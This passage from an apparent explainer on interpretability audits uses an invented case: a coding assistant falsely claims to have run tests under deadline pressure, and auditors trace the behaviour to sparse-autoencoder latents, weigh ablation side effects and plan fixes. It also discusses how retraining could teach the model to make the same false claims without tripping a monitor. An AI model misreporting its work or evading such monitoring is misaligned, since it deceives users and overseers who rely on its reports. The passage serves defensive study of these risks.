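In an invented example, a company's assistant sometimes tells programmers that their tests have passed when it never ran them. It does this on 40% of 500 audit prompts in which the user mentions a deadline. The auditors find a latent that fires on these prompts, and zeroing it lowers the rate to 12%. Zeroing random latents of the same total size leaves the rate between 38% and 41%, and zeroing a latent for formality leaves it at 36%. Scores on ordinary programming problems don't change. The latent seems to be a cause of the false reports, and programming doesn't seem to need it otherwise.

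The auditors next measure the effect of zeroing the mechanism on 10 million tokens of varied text, including fiction, several languages and medical questions. The edit changes the predictions on only 1% of the tokens, so the average KL divergence across all of them is just 0.0005 nats, and even the 99th percentile is close to zero. The auditors therefore look separately at the 100,000 affected tokens, where the average divergence is 0.05 nats and the 99th percentile is 0.9 nats.

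That leaves 1,000 tokens with a divergence above 0.9 nats, few enough to read in context. About 600 of them are in answers about medical symptoms, where the edited model is less likely to tell people to seek help immediately. The latent represents urgency in general, but the audit found it only in connection with deadlines because every audit prompt mentioned one.

The false-report rate is still 12% after the first latent is zeroed, which suggests a duplicate or a backup, so the auditors run the double-removal test that detected backup heads in GPT-2 small. Zeroing a latent for impatient users lowers the rate only from 40% to 39% on its own, but from 12% to 3% when the first latent is already zeroed. This second latent fires on far more text than the first, and zeroing both changes the predictions on a tenth of all tokens, ten times as many as zeroing the first alone.

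The company should not delete either latent's direction from the weights. The medical answers depend on the same information about urgency, so a more precise edit to the first latent would probably still harm them. As a temporary measure, the company can clamp that latent only in programming sessions, where medical questions are rare. It can also compare the assistant's claims with the record of which tests ran. This check is better than relying on any latent because it detects false reports whatever mechanism produced them.

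For a lasting repair, the company can retrain the assistant on examples of accurate test reports. It should not penalise the latent during this training, because the assistant might learn to make the same false claims without activating it, and the latent would then be useless as a warning sign. Before removing the clamp, the company should repeat all the measurements on new prompts, including ones without deadlines, and add several safety tests.

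The decision would be different if the company planned to publish the weights. Other users could leave out the clamp and would not have the record of tests, so the retrained model would have to be good enough without either.

### The gap in scale

The auditors in this example work with latents because nobody has a full decomposition of the weights for a model of that size. The largest full decomposition described here, by Bushnaq and colleagues, covers just under 100 million parameters. Cao and colleagues' largest model is about 120 times bigger, but they decomposed only one of its roughly 250 main weight matrices. A mechanism that spans several layers would be mostly outside that matrix.

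Sparse autoencoders already work on frontier models at the scale of GPT-4o, so an auditor of such a model can find a latent and clamp it. But the auditor can't yet subtract the corresponding mechanism from the weights and check the result against a list of the model's other mechanisms.
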